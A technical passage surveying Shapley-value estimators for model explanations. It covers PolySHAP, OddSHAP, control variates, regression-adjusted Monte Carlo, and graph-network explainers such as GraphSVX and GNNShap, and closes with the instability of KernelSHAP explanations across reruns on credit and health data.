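
Fumagalli and colleagues noticed the same pattern one level up, where a paired fit with all triples matched one with all groups of four. They conjectured that it holds for every odd order and proved it in their later paper on the odd estimator.

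The PolySHAP experiments used 15 games with 8 to 101 players and 30 predictions per game. The models were random forests for tabular data and neural networks for images and text. This table gives the mean squared error with paired sampling for six of the games:

| Model explained | Players | Budget | Coefficients with all triples | KernelSHAP | With all triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals, forest | 12 | 1,140 | 298 | 4.0 × 10⁻² | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
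| Forest fires, forest | 13 | 1,988 | 377 | 4.9 × 10⁻³ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Census income, forest | 14 | 1,590 | 469 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 14 | 1,590 | 469 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Images, vision transformer | 16 | 4,156 | 696 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Breast cancer, forest | 30 | 4,749 | 4,525 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The gains are very large for small forests, which seem to have few effects involving more than four players. They are modest for the neural networks, where larger joint effects remain. On the breast cancer data, the fit has almost as many coefficients as evaluations, and a version with half the triples had nearly four times the error of KernelSHAP. With 60 or more players, the budget allows only a few triples and the improvement is small. In such games, the simpler methods had clearly better Spearman's rank correlations than PolySHAP,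 although PolySHAP identified the top five features well.

### More coefficients from the same evaluations

Adding terms lowers the misfit but leaves fewer evaluations per coefficient. Pairing hides part of this trade-off, so the errors without pairing show it best. A dash marks fits that would need more coefficients than evaluations:

| Terms in the surrogate | DistilBERT, 1,590 evaluations: coefficients | Error | NHANES, 3,174 evaluations: coefficients | Error |
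|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single players | 14 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 79 | 0.012 |
| Plus half of the pairs | about 60 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | about 1,620 | 0.005 |
| Plus all pairs | 105 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3,160 | 0.24 |
| Plus all triples | 469 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ | – | – |
| Plus all groups of four | 1,470 | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | – | – |

On NHANES, a health survey with 79 features, the full pairwise fit has 14 more evaluations than coefficients, and its error is 20 times that of the plain linear fit. Paired KernelSHAP, which accounts for pairwise terms without fitting them, has an error of 0.0026 with the same number of evaluations.

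A rule of thumb from ordinary regression explains the sudden jump. With p coefficients and m evaluations, the error due to the remaining misfit is roughly proportional to p/(m − p). For DistilBERT this factor is 0.07 with all pairs, 0.42 with all triples and 12 with all groups of four. Going from triples to groups of four multiplies the factor by almost 30, and the misfit shrinks too little to make up for that.

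### The odd estimator

The same cancellation means that a surrogate needs to fit only the odd part of a game, the half-difference between complements. In the four-player game it is simply

v_odd(S) = 4z₁ + 2z₂ − 3

and the coefficients of z₁ and z₂ are the Shapley values. The even part, which has no effect on them, is 3 if players 1 and 2 are both present or both absent, and 1 otherwise.

Ordinary interaction terms such as z₁z₂ mix odd and even parts, but the Fourier terms from the section on Lasso do not. When every player switches between present and absent, the Fourier term for a group with an odd number of members changes sign, and the term for an even group stays the same. A surrogate can therefore leave out the terms for all even groups except a constant.

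A four-player game worth 6 when players 1, 2 and 3 are all present, and 0 otherwise, has Shapley values (2, 2, 2, 0). Its odd part has four Fourier terms, for {1}, {2}, {3} and {1, 2, 3}, each with coefficient −0.75. A paired linear fit to the eight coalitions of sizes 1 and 3 gives (2.25, 2.25, 2.25, −0.75) on every run. Adding the Fourier term for {1, 2, 3} to the fit gives the exact Shapley values.

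The hard part is finding the right groups, since 101 players form 166,650 triples. OddSHAP, the estimator that Fumagalli and colleagues built on this idea, chooses them in three steps:

1. Draw complementary pairs of coalitions, spread evenly over the coalition sizes as in Leverage SHAP, and evaluate them.
2. Fit boosted decision trees to the results, convert the trees into Fourier terms with the method of ProxySPEX, and keep the odd groups with the largest coefficients.
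3. Fit a kernel-weighted regression on the single players and the selected groups. Each pair of coalitions supplies one row, whose target is half the difference between their values.

By default, OddSHAP's regression has one coefficient for every ten evaluations. With 30 features and the SHAP library's default budget of 2,108 evaluations, this allows 211 coefficients, 181 of them for groups. With 500 evaluations, only 20 groups fit. Below ten evaluations per feature, OddSHAP skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the trees, which may be biased.

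Fumagalli and colleagues compared the estimators on eight games, with 30 predictions each and about 100 evaluations per player. The table shows each estimator's mean squared error on six of the games, as a multiple of Leverage SHAP's. The tabular models are boosted trees, and the factorial design is a fixed set of coalitions chosen by assuming that effects of five or more players are zero.

| Estimator | DistilBERT (14) | Real estate (15) | Vision transformer (16) | Breast cancer (30) | NHANES (79) | Crime (101) |
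|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolySHAP, order 3 | 1.04 | 0.0009 | 1.09 | 1.25 | – | – |
| Trees alone | 4.7 | 0.10 | 1.3 | 13 | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Trees with correction | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 9.4 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Factorial design | 21 | 0.005 | 15 | 0.02 | – | – |
| OddSHAP | 0.60 | 0.0015 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

OddSHAP is the only method in the table that beats Leverage SHAP on all six games, though it is rarely the best on the small games. The factorial design performs very well when its assumption holds but poorly on the neural networks, which have larger joint effects. "Trees with correction" is the regression-adjusted estimator described below.

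OddSHAP's accuracy also depends on the number of groups. With 10,000 evaluations and about 1,000 coefficients, its error was 6 to 62 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. With one coefficient for every two evaluations, the regression began to overfit and lost part of this gain. The regression's running time grows with the cube of the budget, so Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of groups at large budgets.

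ShapleyOG, the Gaussian process method by Rundel and colleagues from the section on paired sampling, speeds up the adaptive choice of coalitions. Its predecessor ShaplEIG could take hours or days because it refitted its Gaussian process after every evaluation. ShapleyOG refits only occasionally, which cuts this overhead by a factor of up to 1,634. At equal total computing time, it had a lower average error than OddSHAP, the corrected trees and Leverage SHAP when one evaluation took a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations were enough. For models that are faster to evaluate, the time spent choosing coalitions is harder to make up.

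### Control variates

An older approach leaves the surrogate alone and corrects its answer afterwards. In *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2023) run the same estimator on two games with the same coalitions. One is the model's game, and the other is a similar game with Shapley values that a formula gives exactly. The error on the second game is then known, and the method subtracts a multiple of it:

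corrected estimate = estimate for the model − c × (estimate for the similar game − its exact value)

For any fixed c, the correction has mean zero if the estimator is unbiased, so it introduces no bias. The variance is smallest when c is the covariance of the two estimates divided by the variance of the similar game's estimate. The variance is then (1 − ρ²) times the original, where ρ is the correlation between the two estimates. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance, and 0.5 removes 25%.

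A game similar to the four-player game pays 2 for player 1 plus 3 for players 1 and 2 together, so its Shapley values are (3.5, 1.5, 0, 0). From the coalitions {1}, {2} and {3}, KernelSHAP estimates (2, 0, 0, 4) for the original game and (2, 0, 0, 3) for the similar one. The error in the second estimate is (−1.5, −1.5, 0, 3), and subtracting 4/3 of it from (2, 0, 0, 4) gives (4, 2, 0, 0), the original game's exact Shapley values. The correction is exact because each game has a single joint effect, between the same players, so their errors are always proportional.

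Goldwasser and Hooker's ControlSHAP takes the similar game from a Taylor expansion of the model around the input, which uses the model's slopes and, in one version, its curvature. If the tool fills in absent features independently of the present ones, the Shapley values of a second-order expansion can be computed exactly. With the conditional definition of v(S) and normally distributed features, Goldwasser and Hooker use a first-order expansion. For random forests, which have no useful slopes, they measure how the prediction changes over large steps in each feature.

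They tested five datasets, explaining 40 inputs 50 times each with 1,000 coalitions per run. For KernelSHAP with independent fill-ins, each cell of the table gives the reduction in variance for the five features with the highest Shapley values, followed by the reduction in rank changes between runs.

| Model | Simulated | Bank marketing | Breast cancer | Census income | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
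| Logistic regression | 24%, 17% | 84%, 43% | 87%, 54% | 3%, 2% | 94%, 67% |
| Neural network | 22%, 15% | 25%, 8% | 86%, 55% | −1%, 1% | 80%, 45% |
| Random forest | 37%, 19% | 4%, 3% | 14%, 6% | 7%, 4% | 14%, 6% |

The rank measure adds up how many places each feature moves between two runs. For a neural network on the German credit data, it fell from about 60 to about 20 with the conditional definition. That definition also gave larger gains on the census data, where the variance fell by 59% for logistic regression and 51% for the neural network. Random forests gained little on the real datasets under either definition, because a smooth expansion approximates a step function poorly.

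These are direct measurements of agreement between reruns, which the PolySHAP and OddSHAP studies lack, but the baseline was KernelSHAP without pairing. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest that their correction adds to the benefit of pairing, which seems doubtful for independent fill-ins. In that case, a second-order expansion produces a game with at most pairwise effects, which a paired fit already estimates exactly, so the correction is zero apart from any noise in the individual values v(S). The first-order version for correlated features does not have this problem, since its game can contain joint effects of more than two features.

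ControlSHAP also estimates a separate c for each feature, so the corrections may not cancel out, and the corrected KernelSHAP values may no longer add up exactly to the total.

Other estimators use similar games that are simpler or take less compute to evaluate. *Adalina* (2026) subtracts one constant from every value of v, choosing the constant that minimises the error. This leaves the Shapley values unchanged, because a constant game has Shapley values of zero, and it removes the noise that a large constant in v adds to an unbiased weighted average. In data valuation, where each evaluation means training a model, *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) uses a faster substitute, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier or a shortened training run. The saving depends on how closely the substitute tracks the real model and how much compute it needs.

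### Regression-adjusted estimators

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, combine a fitted surrogate with a control variate. Their method, Regression MSR, learns the similar game f from the sampled coalitions, computes its Shapley values exactly, and then estimates the Shapley values of the remainder v − f:

estimate for i = φᵢ(f) + average over the sampled S of [ v(S) − f(S) ] × aᵢ(S) / (probability of drawing S)

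Here aᵢ(S) is the coefficient of v(S) in the Shapley formula, 1/(s C(n, s)) if player i is in S and −1/((n − s) C(n, s)) if not. The variance depends on the squared differences between v and f, not on the squared values of v. The correction accounts for whatever f misses, so f can be any model whose Shapley values are quick to compute, including a tree ensemble.

If f is linear and the tool uses the same coalitions for fitting and correcting, the correction is always zero and the method reduces to Leverage SHAP. In that sense, KernelSHAP and its relatives already include a linear control variate, so a real gain requires a richer f.

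Trees fit their own training points too closely, so the gaps on those points are too small and the correction is too weak. Witter and colleagues solve this with cross-fitting. They split the sample into ten parts, fit f on nine and correct it on the tenth, repeat this for each part, and average the ten estimates. The result is unbiased, and for trees it was more accurate than the version without splitting in 90 of 112 comparisons, but it took 2.6 to 9.9 times as long to run.

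With 40 evaluations per player on eight datasets, the tree version's mean error was 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's and 6.5 times lower than that of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP. Its error was 31 times lower than Leverage SHAP's on the census income data, where the explained model was a neural network, but about 50% higher on the real estate data, where both errors were tiny. For datasets with 30 or more features, the explained models were random forests, which a tree surrogate can imitate unusually well.

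The choice of trees matters most when evaluations are scarce. At small budgets, the tree version was less accurate than KernelSHAP because it had too few coalitions to learn from. In the PolySHAP experiments, it had about six times the error of paired KernelSHAP even with 2,900 evaluations, on a synthetic dataset with 60 features in correlated groups. Witter and colleagues report that ProxySPEX, which reduces its trees to a few Fourier terms, beats KernelSHAP with up to about five evaluations per player and loses to it at larger budgets. ProxySPEX does not correct for its surrogate's errors, so its error is not guaranteed to go to zero with more evaluations.

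## Node and feature coalitions in graph networks: GraphSVX and GNNShap

Most of the games so far had a fixed list of players, such as the columns of a table. A graph neural network (GNN) works on connected items, such as the atoms of a molecule or papers that cite one another. Each item is a node with its own features, and each connection is an edge. Every layer of the network updates each node's state by combining it with messages from the node's neighbours, so after k layers the state depends on nodes up to k steps away. The network predicts something about one node, such as a paper's subject, or about the whole graph, such as whether a molecule causes mutations.

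Nodes, edges and features all affect the prediction, so they can all be players, and the number of players can be large. Cora, a network of 2,708 machine-learning papers, has 1,433 word features per paper, and a paper can easily have more than 100 edges within two steps.

A node can also be made absent from a graph in several ways. *TopoSHAP* (2026) sets an absent node's features to zero, removes its edges and leaves it out of the final pooling step. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) by default keeps the edges and replaces the absent node's features with the graph's average. The two rules define different value functions, so they give different Shapley values. When Heidari and Rabusseau tried both kinds of rule on 15 small molecules, their surrogate recovered the Shapley values less accurately under node removal, even with more capacity. They attribute this to messages being rerouted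 when a node is removed, which makes v less smooth. Reruns of a sampled regression probably also disagree more under node removal, since they differ only where the surrogate fails to match v.

### How GraphSVX builds its coalitions

*GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) adapts KernelSHAP to graph networks. To explain the prediction for one node, it uses that node's features and all the other nodes as players. An absent feature takes its average value in the dataset, and an absent node loses all its edges. GraphSVX runs the network on each altered graph, records the score of the predicted class and fits a linear surrogate with the Shapley kernel.

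Removing edges can disconnect distant nodes. If a coalition contains a node three steps away but none of the nodes in between, no message from it can reach the explained node, so it seems to have no effect. GraphSVX therefore finds the shortest paths between the two nodes, picks one at random and restores its edges, giving the nodes along the way neutral features. This raised the accuracy of the explanations by 19% on average on two synthetic datasets where distant nodes matter, and made no difference on two others. But it also makes v(S) random when there are several equally short paths, so even two runs that evaluate every coalition may disagree.

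GraphSVX also removes players before sampling. In a network with k layers, nodes more than k steps away cannot send a message to the explained node, so GraphSVX leaves them out. It also drops features whose values are close to the dataset average, because replacing them with the average changes little. When Duval and Malliaros kept all these players in the regression, these features received 5% of the total attribution on average and the distant nodes 8%. The 8% is probably almost all estimation error, since those nodes cannot affect the prediction.

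GraphSVX reduces the number of possible masks most by sampling feature masks and node masks separately. It draws feature masks with all other nodes absent, and node masks with all features present. With ten features and ten neighbours, this leaves 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 possible masks instead of 1,048,576. GraphSVX then fits one regression to all the sampled masks, with very large weights on the empty coalition, the full coalition and the coalition with all features but no other nodes.

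Duval and Malliaros report that sampling features and nodes separately gives identical explanations with fewer samples. This can only be true in general if features and nodes have no joint effects. In the four-player game, a coalition is worth 2 if it contains player 1, and 4 more if it also contains player 2. Suppose players 1 and 3 are features and players 2 and 4 are neighbouring nodes. The feature masks never include player 2, so player 1 gets 2. The node masks always include player 1, so player 2 gets the whole joint effect of 4. The explanation is (2, 4, 0, 0) even if GraphSVX evaluates every allowed mask, while the Shapley values are (4, 2, 0, 0). Separate sampling gives every joint effect between features and nodes to the nodes. This does not happen when GraphSVX explains a prediction about a whole graph, because the players are then either all nodes or all features.

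### The SmarterSeparate sampler

GraphSVX divides its budget between feature masks and node masks in proportion to the number of players of each kind. Within each kind, a sampler called SmarterSeparate chooses the masks:

1. It spends 90% of the budget on the smallest and largest coalitions. It starts with the empty and the full coalition, then adds every coalition with one player present or one absent, then every coalition with two present or two absent, and so on while the budget covers the whole layer.
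2. When the next layer no longer fits, it draws coalitions from that layer one at a time and favours players it has rarely used. Each player starts with a score of 1, which falls to 1/2 after one appearance and 1/3 after two. The sampler picks at random among the groups with the highest total score, then flips a coin to decide whether the members of that group are the only players present or the only ones absent.
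3. It fills the last 10% of the budget with random masks, in which each player is present with probability one half.

ST-SHAP also fills the layers in order, for tabular data. The scores in step 2 are new, and they keep the number of times each player appears nearly equal. But step 2 does not add complements, so the even part of the surrogate's misfit cancels only in the complete layers.

The random masks in step 3 hardly affect the result, because GraphSVX gives each mask its plain kernel weight. With 20 neighbours and a budget of 1,000 node masks, the complete layers take 422 masks, step 2 adds 478 from the third layer, and step 3 adds 100 random ones, mostly with seven to 13 players present. Leaving out the constraints, these 100 masks carry about 0.02% of the total weight, whereas coalitions with four to 16 players hold 44% in the full regression. The fit depends almost entirely on the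 first two layers, which hold 95% of its weight, compared with 45% in the full regression. It therefore has the same bias as ST-SHAP when joint effects involve many players.

### Accuracy against planted motifs

Duval and Malliaros compared samplers on four synthetic datasets. Each dataset attaches small patterns called motifs to a random graph or a binary tree. The motifs are five-node "houses" in BA-Shapes and BA-Community, six-node rings in Tree-Cycles, and three-by-three grids in Tree-Grid. A three-layer network learns to predict each node's role, for example whether it belongs to the top, middle or bottom of a house. The researchers treat the motif's nodes as the correct explanation and check whether the explainer ranks them highest.

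The table gives this motif accuracy for five ways of choosing masks. "Smart" takes masks with high kernel weight first, and "SmartSeparate" also separates features from nodes. All have the same budget except the last, which evaluates nearly every combination of nodes and features.

| Dataset | Random masks | Smart | SmartSeparate | SmarterSeparate | Near-complete enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
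| BA-Shapes | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| BA-Community | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

SmarterSeparate scores highest on every dataset, and Duval and Malliaros conclude that it allocates its samples efficiently. But near-complete enumeration, which should come closest to the Shapley values, scores below even random masks on BA-Shapes. A sampler that outscores enumeration is therefore not estimating the Shapley values better. The results for different sample sizes support this. On Tree-Cycles, GraphSVX scored 0.83 with 500 samples, 0.95 with 1,500 and 0.88 with 3,000, close to the 0.87 from enumeration. More samples helped up to a point, after which the explanation moved away from the motif.

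Scoring explanations against the motif can be misleading because the network may not use the whole motif. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that, on the house dataset, the smaller squares and triangles within the house lead to the correct prediction about as reliably as the full house. If a network recognises a house by its triangular roof, the exact Shapley values of the lower nodes may be near zero, and an accurate explanation then loses points for ranking those nodes low. An explainer that wrongly spreads credit to nearby nodes can score higher. The network also makes mistakes, with a test accuracy of only 87% on Tree-Grid, but the motif still counts as the correct explanation.

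Later benchmarks have the same weakness if they define the correct explanations in advance. The graph generator in *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) marks every motif node within the network's reach as part of the true explanation, without checking which nodes the trained network relies on. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues argue that an explanation has to reflect the model's behaviour, even where the model has learned something other than the intended pattern.

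In another test, which does not need motifs, Duval and Malliaros added 20% meaningless features to Cora and to PubMed, a network of medical papers, retrained the models and explained 50 predictions. Almost none of the added features appeared among GraphSVX's top features, and a similar test with meaningless nodes gave almost the same result. These results are good evidence that GraphSVX gives little credit to players that the model ignores, but the tests don't check how it divides credit among the others.

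In their ablation, Duval and Malliaros also compared two versions of the surrogate, which they call weighted least squares and weighted linear regression. The results were nearly the same, with the second slightly better. The two names usually mean the same thing, so the difference is probably in how the program solves the regression. A weighted Lasso added little on these datasets, which they describe as small and sparse, and they recommend it only for shorter explanations. Leaving out the empty and full coalitions, which enforce the efficiency constraint, gave identical explanations most of the time.

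Motif accuracy depends only on which nodes rank highest, and a Lasso that shrinks every coefficient by the same amount doesn't change their order. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the choice of regression affects the sizes of the coefficients, or how much the ranking or the sizes vary between runs.

### Similar nodes instead of reruns

Duval and Malliaros describe GraphSVX's explanations as unique and stable "by definition". That is true of exact Shapley values, but GraphSVX draws some of its masks at random. Their stability measurement does not test the effect of this sampling, because it compares the explanations of different nodes that have the same role in a motif, which Kelodjou and colleagues would call robustness. The variance in accuracy stayed below 0.1 on every dataset, but this is a loose limit. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed 0.25, and a variance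 of 0.1 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.32.

Nerini and colleagues measure agreement between reruns directly. They explain the same input twice, scale both explanations to length one and compute

stability = 1 − (distance between the two) / 2

averaged over many pairs of runs. Identical explanations score 1 and exactly opposite ones score 0, while two unrelated explanations score about 0.29. They tested eight explainers on ten tasks and generated about two million explanations. Many widely used methods were very stable but did poorly on a measure called pertinence, which checks whether removing inputs in the order of the explanation changes the prediction faster than removing them in random order.

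Symmetry in graphs complicates comparisons of top-k sets. Two atoms in symmetric positions of a molecule have equal Shapley values, but a list of the top five nodes may have room for only one of them. *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tested ways of breaking such ties. Always taking the node that comes first in the data gave a Jaccard overlap of 1 between runs, and choosing at random gave 0.80. In 93% of cases, the two choices were mirror images of each other and had identical fidelity. A sampled regression breaks these ties at random because noise gives symmetric nodes slightly different estimates, so its overlap can be low even when its estimates are accurate. Reporting all the tied nodes together avoids the problem. For GNNExplainer, an older method that learns a mask instead of sampling coalitions, ties accounted for only 0.4%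 of the pairs of runs that disagreed.

### GNNShap samples every size

Akkas (2024) argues in *GNNShap* that GraphSVX concentrates on very small and very large coalitions and may miss useful information in between. GNNShap uses edges as players and samples coalitions of every size. Each size gets a quota of samples proportional to its total kernel weight, which matches the average number that KernelSHAP would draw at random. If a quota exceeds the number of coalitions of that size, GNNShap evaluates each of them once and gives the surplus to the other sizes. It also adds the complement of every coalition. The middle sizes then have the same share of the total regression weight as in the full kernel. This design resembles the hybrid in the *kernelshap* package, but with fixed quotas instead of random sizes.

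With 30 edges and 25,000 samples, for example, GNNShap includes all 930 coalitions of sizes 1, 2, 28 and 29 and spreads the other 24,070 samples over sizes 3 to 27. Size 15 gets about 670 samples from its 155 million coalitions, and these samples share the total weight of all coalitions of that size. The random masks in GraphSVX also come mostly from the middle sizes, so the two samplers differ mainly in how much weight they give these coalitions.

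GNNShap allows repeated coalitions because checking for repeats slows sampling on a graphics processor. Akkas found no clear benefit from unique coalitions when there were enough samples, which agrees with Musco and Witter's results for datasets with 60 or more features.

Before sampling, GNNShap removes edges that cannot carry a message to the explained node within the model's layers. On a network of Facebook pages, this reduces the average number of players from 7,374 to 948. The removed edges have a Shapley value of zero, so removing them reduces computation without adding bias.

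Akkas tested GNNShap on six networks with two-layer models, explaining 100 nodes in each and repeating every experiment five times. To isolate the effect of sampling, Akkas also tested SVXSampler, which puts GraphSVX's sampler into GNNShap's code with edges as players. The table shows how much the predicted probability changes after removing the least important 30% of edges (smaller is better) and after removing the ten most important edges (larger is better). Both methods use 10,000 samples.

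| Network | Average players | Least important removed: SVXSampler | GNNShap | Most important removed: SVXSampler | GNNShap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 159 | 0.062 | 0.009 | 0.200 | 0.206 |
| CiteSeer | 25 | 0.045 | 0.020 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| PubMed | 245 | 0.093 | 0.011 | 0.131 | 0.136 |
| Coauthor-CS | 162 | 0.097 | 0.015 | 0.218 | 0.228 |
| Coauthor-Physics | 429 | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.097 | 0.102 |
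| Facebook | 858 | 0.130 | 0.015 | 0.168 | 0.175 |

Both samplers find the most important edges about equally well, but GNNShap is two to nine times better at finding the unimportant ones. The bias from incomplete layers probably explains the difference, because it can give negative values to players with no effect, as in the fifteen-player game in the ST-SHAP section. GNNShap ranks edges by absolute value, so an edge with no effect could rank above one with a small real effect.

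The original GraphSVX did worse than GNNShap in 11 of the 12 comparisons and slightly better in one, the most important edges in PubMed. SVXSampler is the fairer baseline because the original GraphSVX used only 1,000 samples and treated nodes as players, so Akkas had to convert its node scores into edge scores.

GNNShap is also much faster than GraphSVX. Explaining 100 nodes of the Facebook network took GNNShap 15 seconds with 10,000 samples, while GraphSVX needed 56 minutes with 1,000. Most of the gain comes from running the network on many altered graphs at once, which alone made the predictions 12 to 104 times faster. On Reddit, with about 7,200 edges per explanation, GNNShap took three minutes, and GraphSVX did not finish a run within five hours. The speed matters for stability because GNNShap can use more samples in the same time.

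The average fidelity over 100 nodes was almost identical across the five repeats, with standard deviations that round to 0.000 for GNNShap on all six networks. An average can hide large changes in individual explanations, though, and fidelity doesn't measure the distance from the Shapley values. GNNShap also offers no guarantee on its error, as Akkas acknowledges. For the largest neighbourhoods, 10,000 samples are too few to give a unique answer. One node in Coauthor-Physics has 10,530 edges within reach, and a paired fit with that many players needs at least 21,058 evaluations.

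### Connected coalitions and exact comparisons

None of these samplers uses the graph to decide which players belong together. In a large, sparse graph, a small random coalition mostly consists of scattered nodes that cannot exchange messages. Heidari and Rabusseau therefore draw from a mixture of three sources:

- coalitions of a random size, with every size from 0 to n equally likely
- connected coalitions, which start from a random node and add random neighbours until they reach the chosen size
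- single nodes and pairs, with an option to favour pairs joined by an edge

The method fits a tensor network to the results as a surrogate. The network stores a small array of numbers for each node and links the arrays along the edges of the graph. The size of the links limits how complicated the joint effects between two parts of the graph can be. The surrogate has no coefficients that can be read off as Shapley values, so the method computes them from average marginal contributions. If every other player is present with probability t, a player's average marginal contribution is a polynomial in t, and the average of that polynomial over t from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value. In the four-player game, the polynomials for players 1 and 2 are 2 + 4t and 4t, so their Shapley values are 4 and 2. This step adds no sampling noise because the surrogate gives the polynomials exactly.

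This approach needs no Shapley kernel, so the mixture can favour any coalitions that help the surrogate learn v. However, the estimates may be biased. If the tensor network cannot represent the game, training it on more coalitions will not eliminate the error. Heidari and Rabusseau prove that a surrogate within ε of v on every coalition gives Shapley values within 2ε of the true ones.

The mixture had a modest effect on the Shapley values, and the researchers report that drawing coalitions uniformly already works well. In one test on 20 molecules, they added masks that differ from others in a group of three mutually connected atoms. Similarity to the exact values rose only from 0.978 to 0.986 for single nodes, but from 0.48 to 0.91 for joint effects of three nodes. Uniform sampling with the same larger budget reached 0.75 for three nodes, so more than half of that gain came from using more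 masks.

Heidari and Rabusseau also compared GraphSVX with exact Shapley values, which the motif tests do not do. On molecules with up to 20 atoms, they computed v for every coalition and measured the cosine similarity between the estimated and exact explanations, which is 1 if the two are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. GraphSVX averaged 0.45 (standard deviation 0.66 across graphs) on the Mutagenicity dataset and 0.30 (standard deviation 0.51) on a second set of small graphs. The tensor network averaged above 0.99 on both. With GraphSVX's averages, standard deviations this large are possible only if some of its explanations had a negative similarity to the exact ones. If GraphSVX kept its own rule for absent nodes in this test, part of the gap comes from the different value function and not from sampling.

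At a budget of 500 evaluations, the tensor network's accuracy also varied three to five times less across graphs than that of two other sampling methods. However, the researchers fixed the random seed for both the coalitions and the surrogate's starting values, so a rerun with a new seed could still produce a different explanation.

For some small graphs, exact Shapley values can be computed without sampling. GraphSHAP-IQ, which Heidari and Rabusseau use as a baseline, does this by evaluating every coalition within each node's neighbourhood, because a network with few layers combines information only within those neighbourhoods. For a molecule with 41 atoms, this took 86,319 evaluations and about three minutes, whereas the full game has more than two trillion coalitions. The computation doubles with each node added to the largest neighbourhood, and a molecule with 47 atoms took 15 minutes.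 On a dataset of proteins with up to 620 nodes, the method could handle fewer than 30% of the graphs.

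## Repeated runs on credit and health data: how much instability coalition sampling explains

Most of the experiments so far reran an explainer on the same background data, so only the coalitions changed between runs. In everyday use, a tool often also draws new background rows for each run, which changes the value function v. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much KernelSHAP's explanations differ between such runs on credit, income and diabetes data. On three of their four main datasets, the budget covers every coalition, so with a fixed model all the disagreement comes from the background rows.

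### Five runs for each prediction

Hwang and colleagues used decision trees, random forests, XGBoost, small neural networks and FT-Transformer, a neural network that applies the attention mechanism of language models to table columns. They explained each test row five times, with 100 background rows per run, and compared all ten pairs of runs.

They varied two random seeds separately. Some runs retrained the model with a new seed, so the explanations could differ because the models did. Others kept the trained model and changed the explainer's seed, which selects the background rows. The last column of the table shows how often two runs of the second kind differed in which three features ranked highest, for FT-Transformer with randomly drawn background rows.

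| Dataset | Features | Training rows | Possible coalitions | Budget | Run pairs with different top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 790 | 65,534 | 1,024 | 28% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 313 | 254 | 256 | 30% |
| ACS Income | 8 | 36,768 | 254 | 256 | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 36,000 | 1,022 | 1,024 | 49% |

The budgets of 256 and 1,024 are just large enough to cover every coalition of eight and ten features, respectively, so only German Credit involves random sampling of coalitions.

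Retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than a new explainer seed did on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that a third source of instability, the split into training and test data, can easily be mixed into such a comparison. When each of 50 models had its own split, 162 pairs of features (37%) had an unstable order. When all 50 models used the same training and test rows, the number fell to 102 (23%).

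### Small changes in amounts, large changes in rank

On Give Me Some Credit, where the model predicts serious delinquency within two years, even the top-ranked feature changes between runs. Hwang and colleagues defined the consensus top feature as the one with the largest average absolute attribution over the five runs. With FT-Transformer, it ranked first in 70.2% of runs with random background rows and in 80.3% with compressed background data, a subset chosen to resemble the full data closely. With random rows, the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs, and all five runs agreed for only about a third of the borrowers. On German Credit and Diabetes, the consensus top feature ranked first in 96% to 97% of runs.

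The Euclidean distance between runs gives a much calmer picture. To judge whether a distance is large, Hwang and colleagues compare it with a randomised reference level. For Euclidean distance, this is the typical distance between two explanations that each split a total T among the n features at random:

√( [ 2T² / (κ + 1) ] × [ 1 − ρ²/r − (1 − ρ)²/(n − r) ] )

Here ρ is the average share that goes to the top r features, and κ sets how closely the random splits stay around their average. The researchers fixed T at 0.4 and used the smallest result across several values of ρ and κ as the threshold, which is about 0.125 for ten features. No pair of runs on Give Me Some Credit exceeded it.

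This threshold is very lenient for that dataset. Only 6.7% of the borrowers default, so most predictions are probably close to the average, leaving much less than 0.4 to divide among the features. If one run attributed a total of 0.08 entirely to income and another attributed it entirely to age, the two explanations would be 0.11 apart and still pass.

The reference for rankings has the opposite problem. It comes from the Mallows model, which generates random variations of one central ranking and multiplies a ranking's probability by a factor q for each pair of features it reverses. Hwang and colleagues tried q values of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and again took the lowest average distance as the threshold, which is 0.298 for the top three features on German Credit. The Jaccard distance, one minus the overlap, can only be 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1 for two sets of three, so replacing a single feature is enough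 to exceed the threshold.

The 49% for Give Me Some Credit is thus the share of run pairs with different top-three sets. Two rankings drawn from the reference Mallows model with q = 0.3 would have different top-three sets about 57% of the time, which is more often than in these runs. The raw frequencies are easier to interpret than the comparisons with either threshold.

On Give Me Some Credit, explanations from 100 random rows were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from those computed with all training rows, depending on the model. But several features have nearly equal attributions, so a rejected applicant who receives three reasons may get a different list on the next run.

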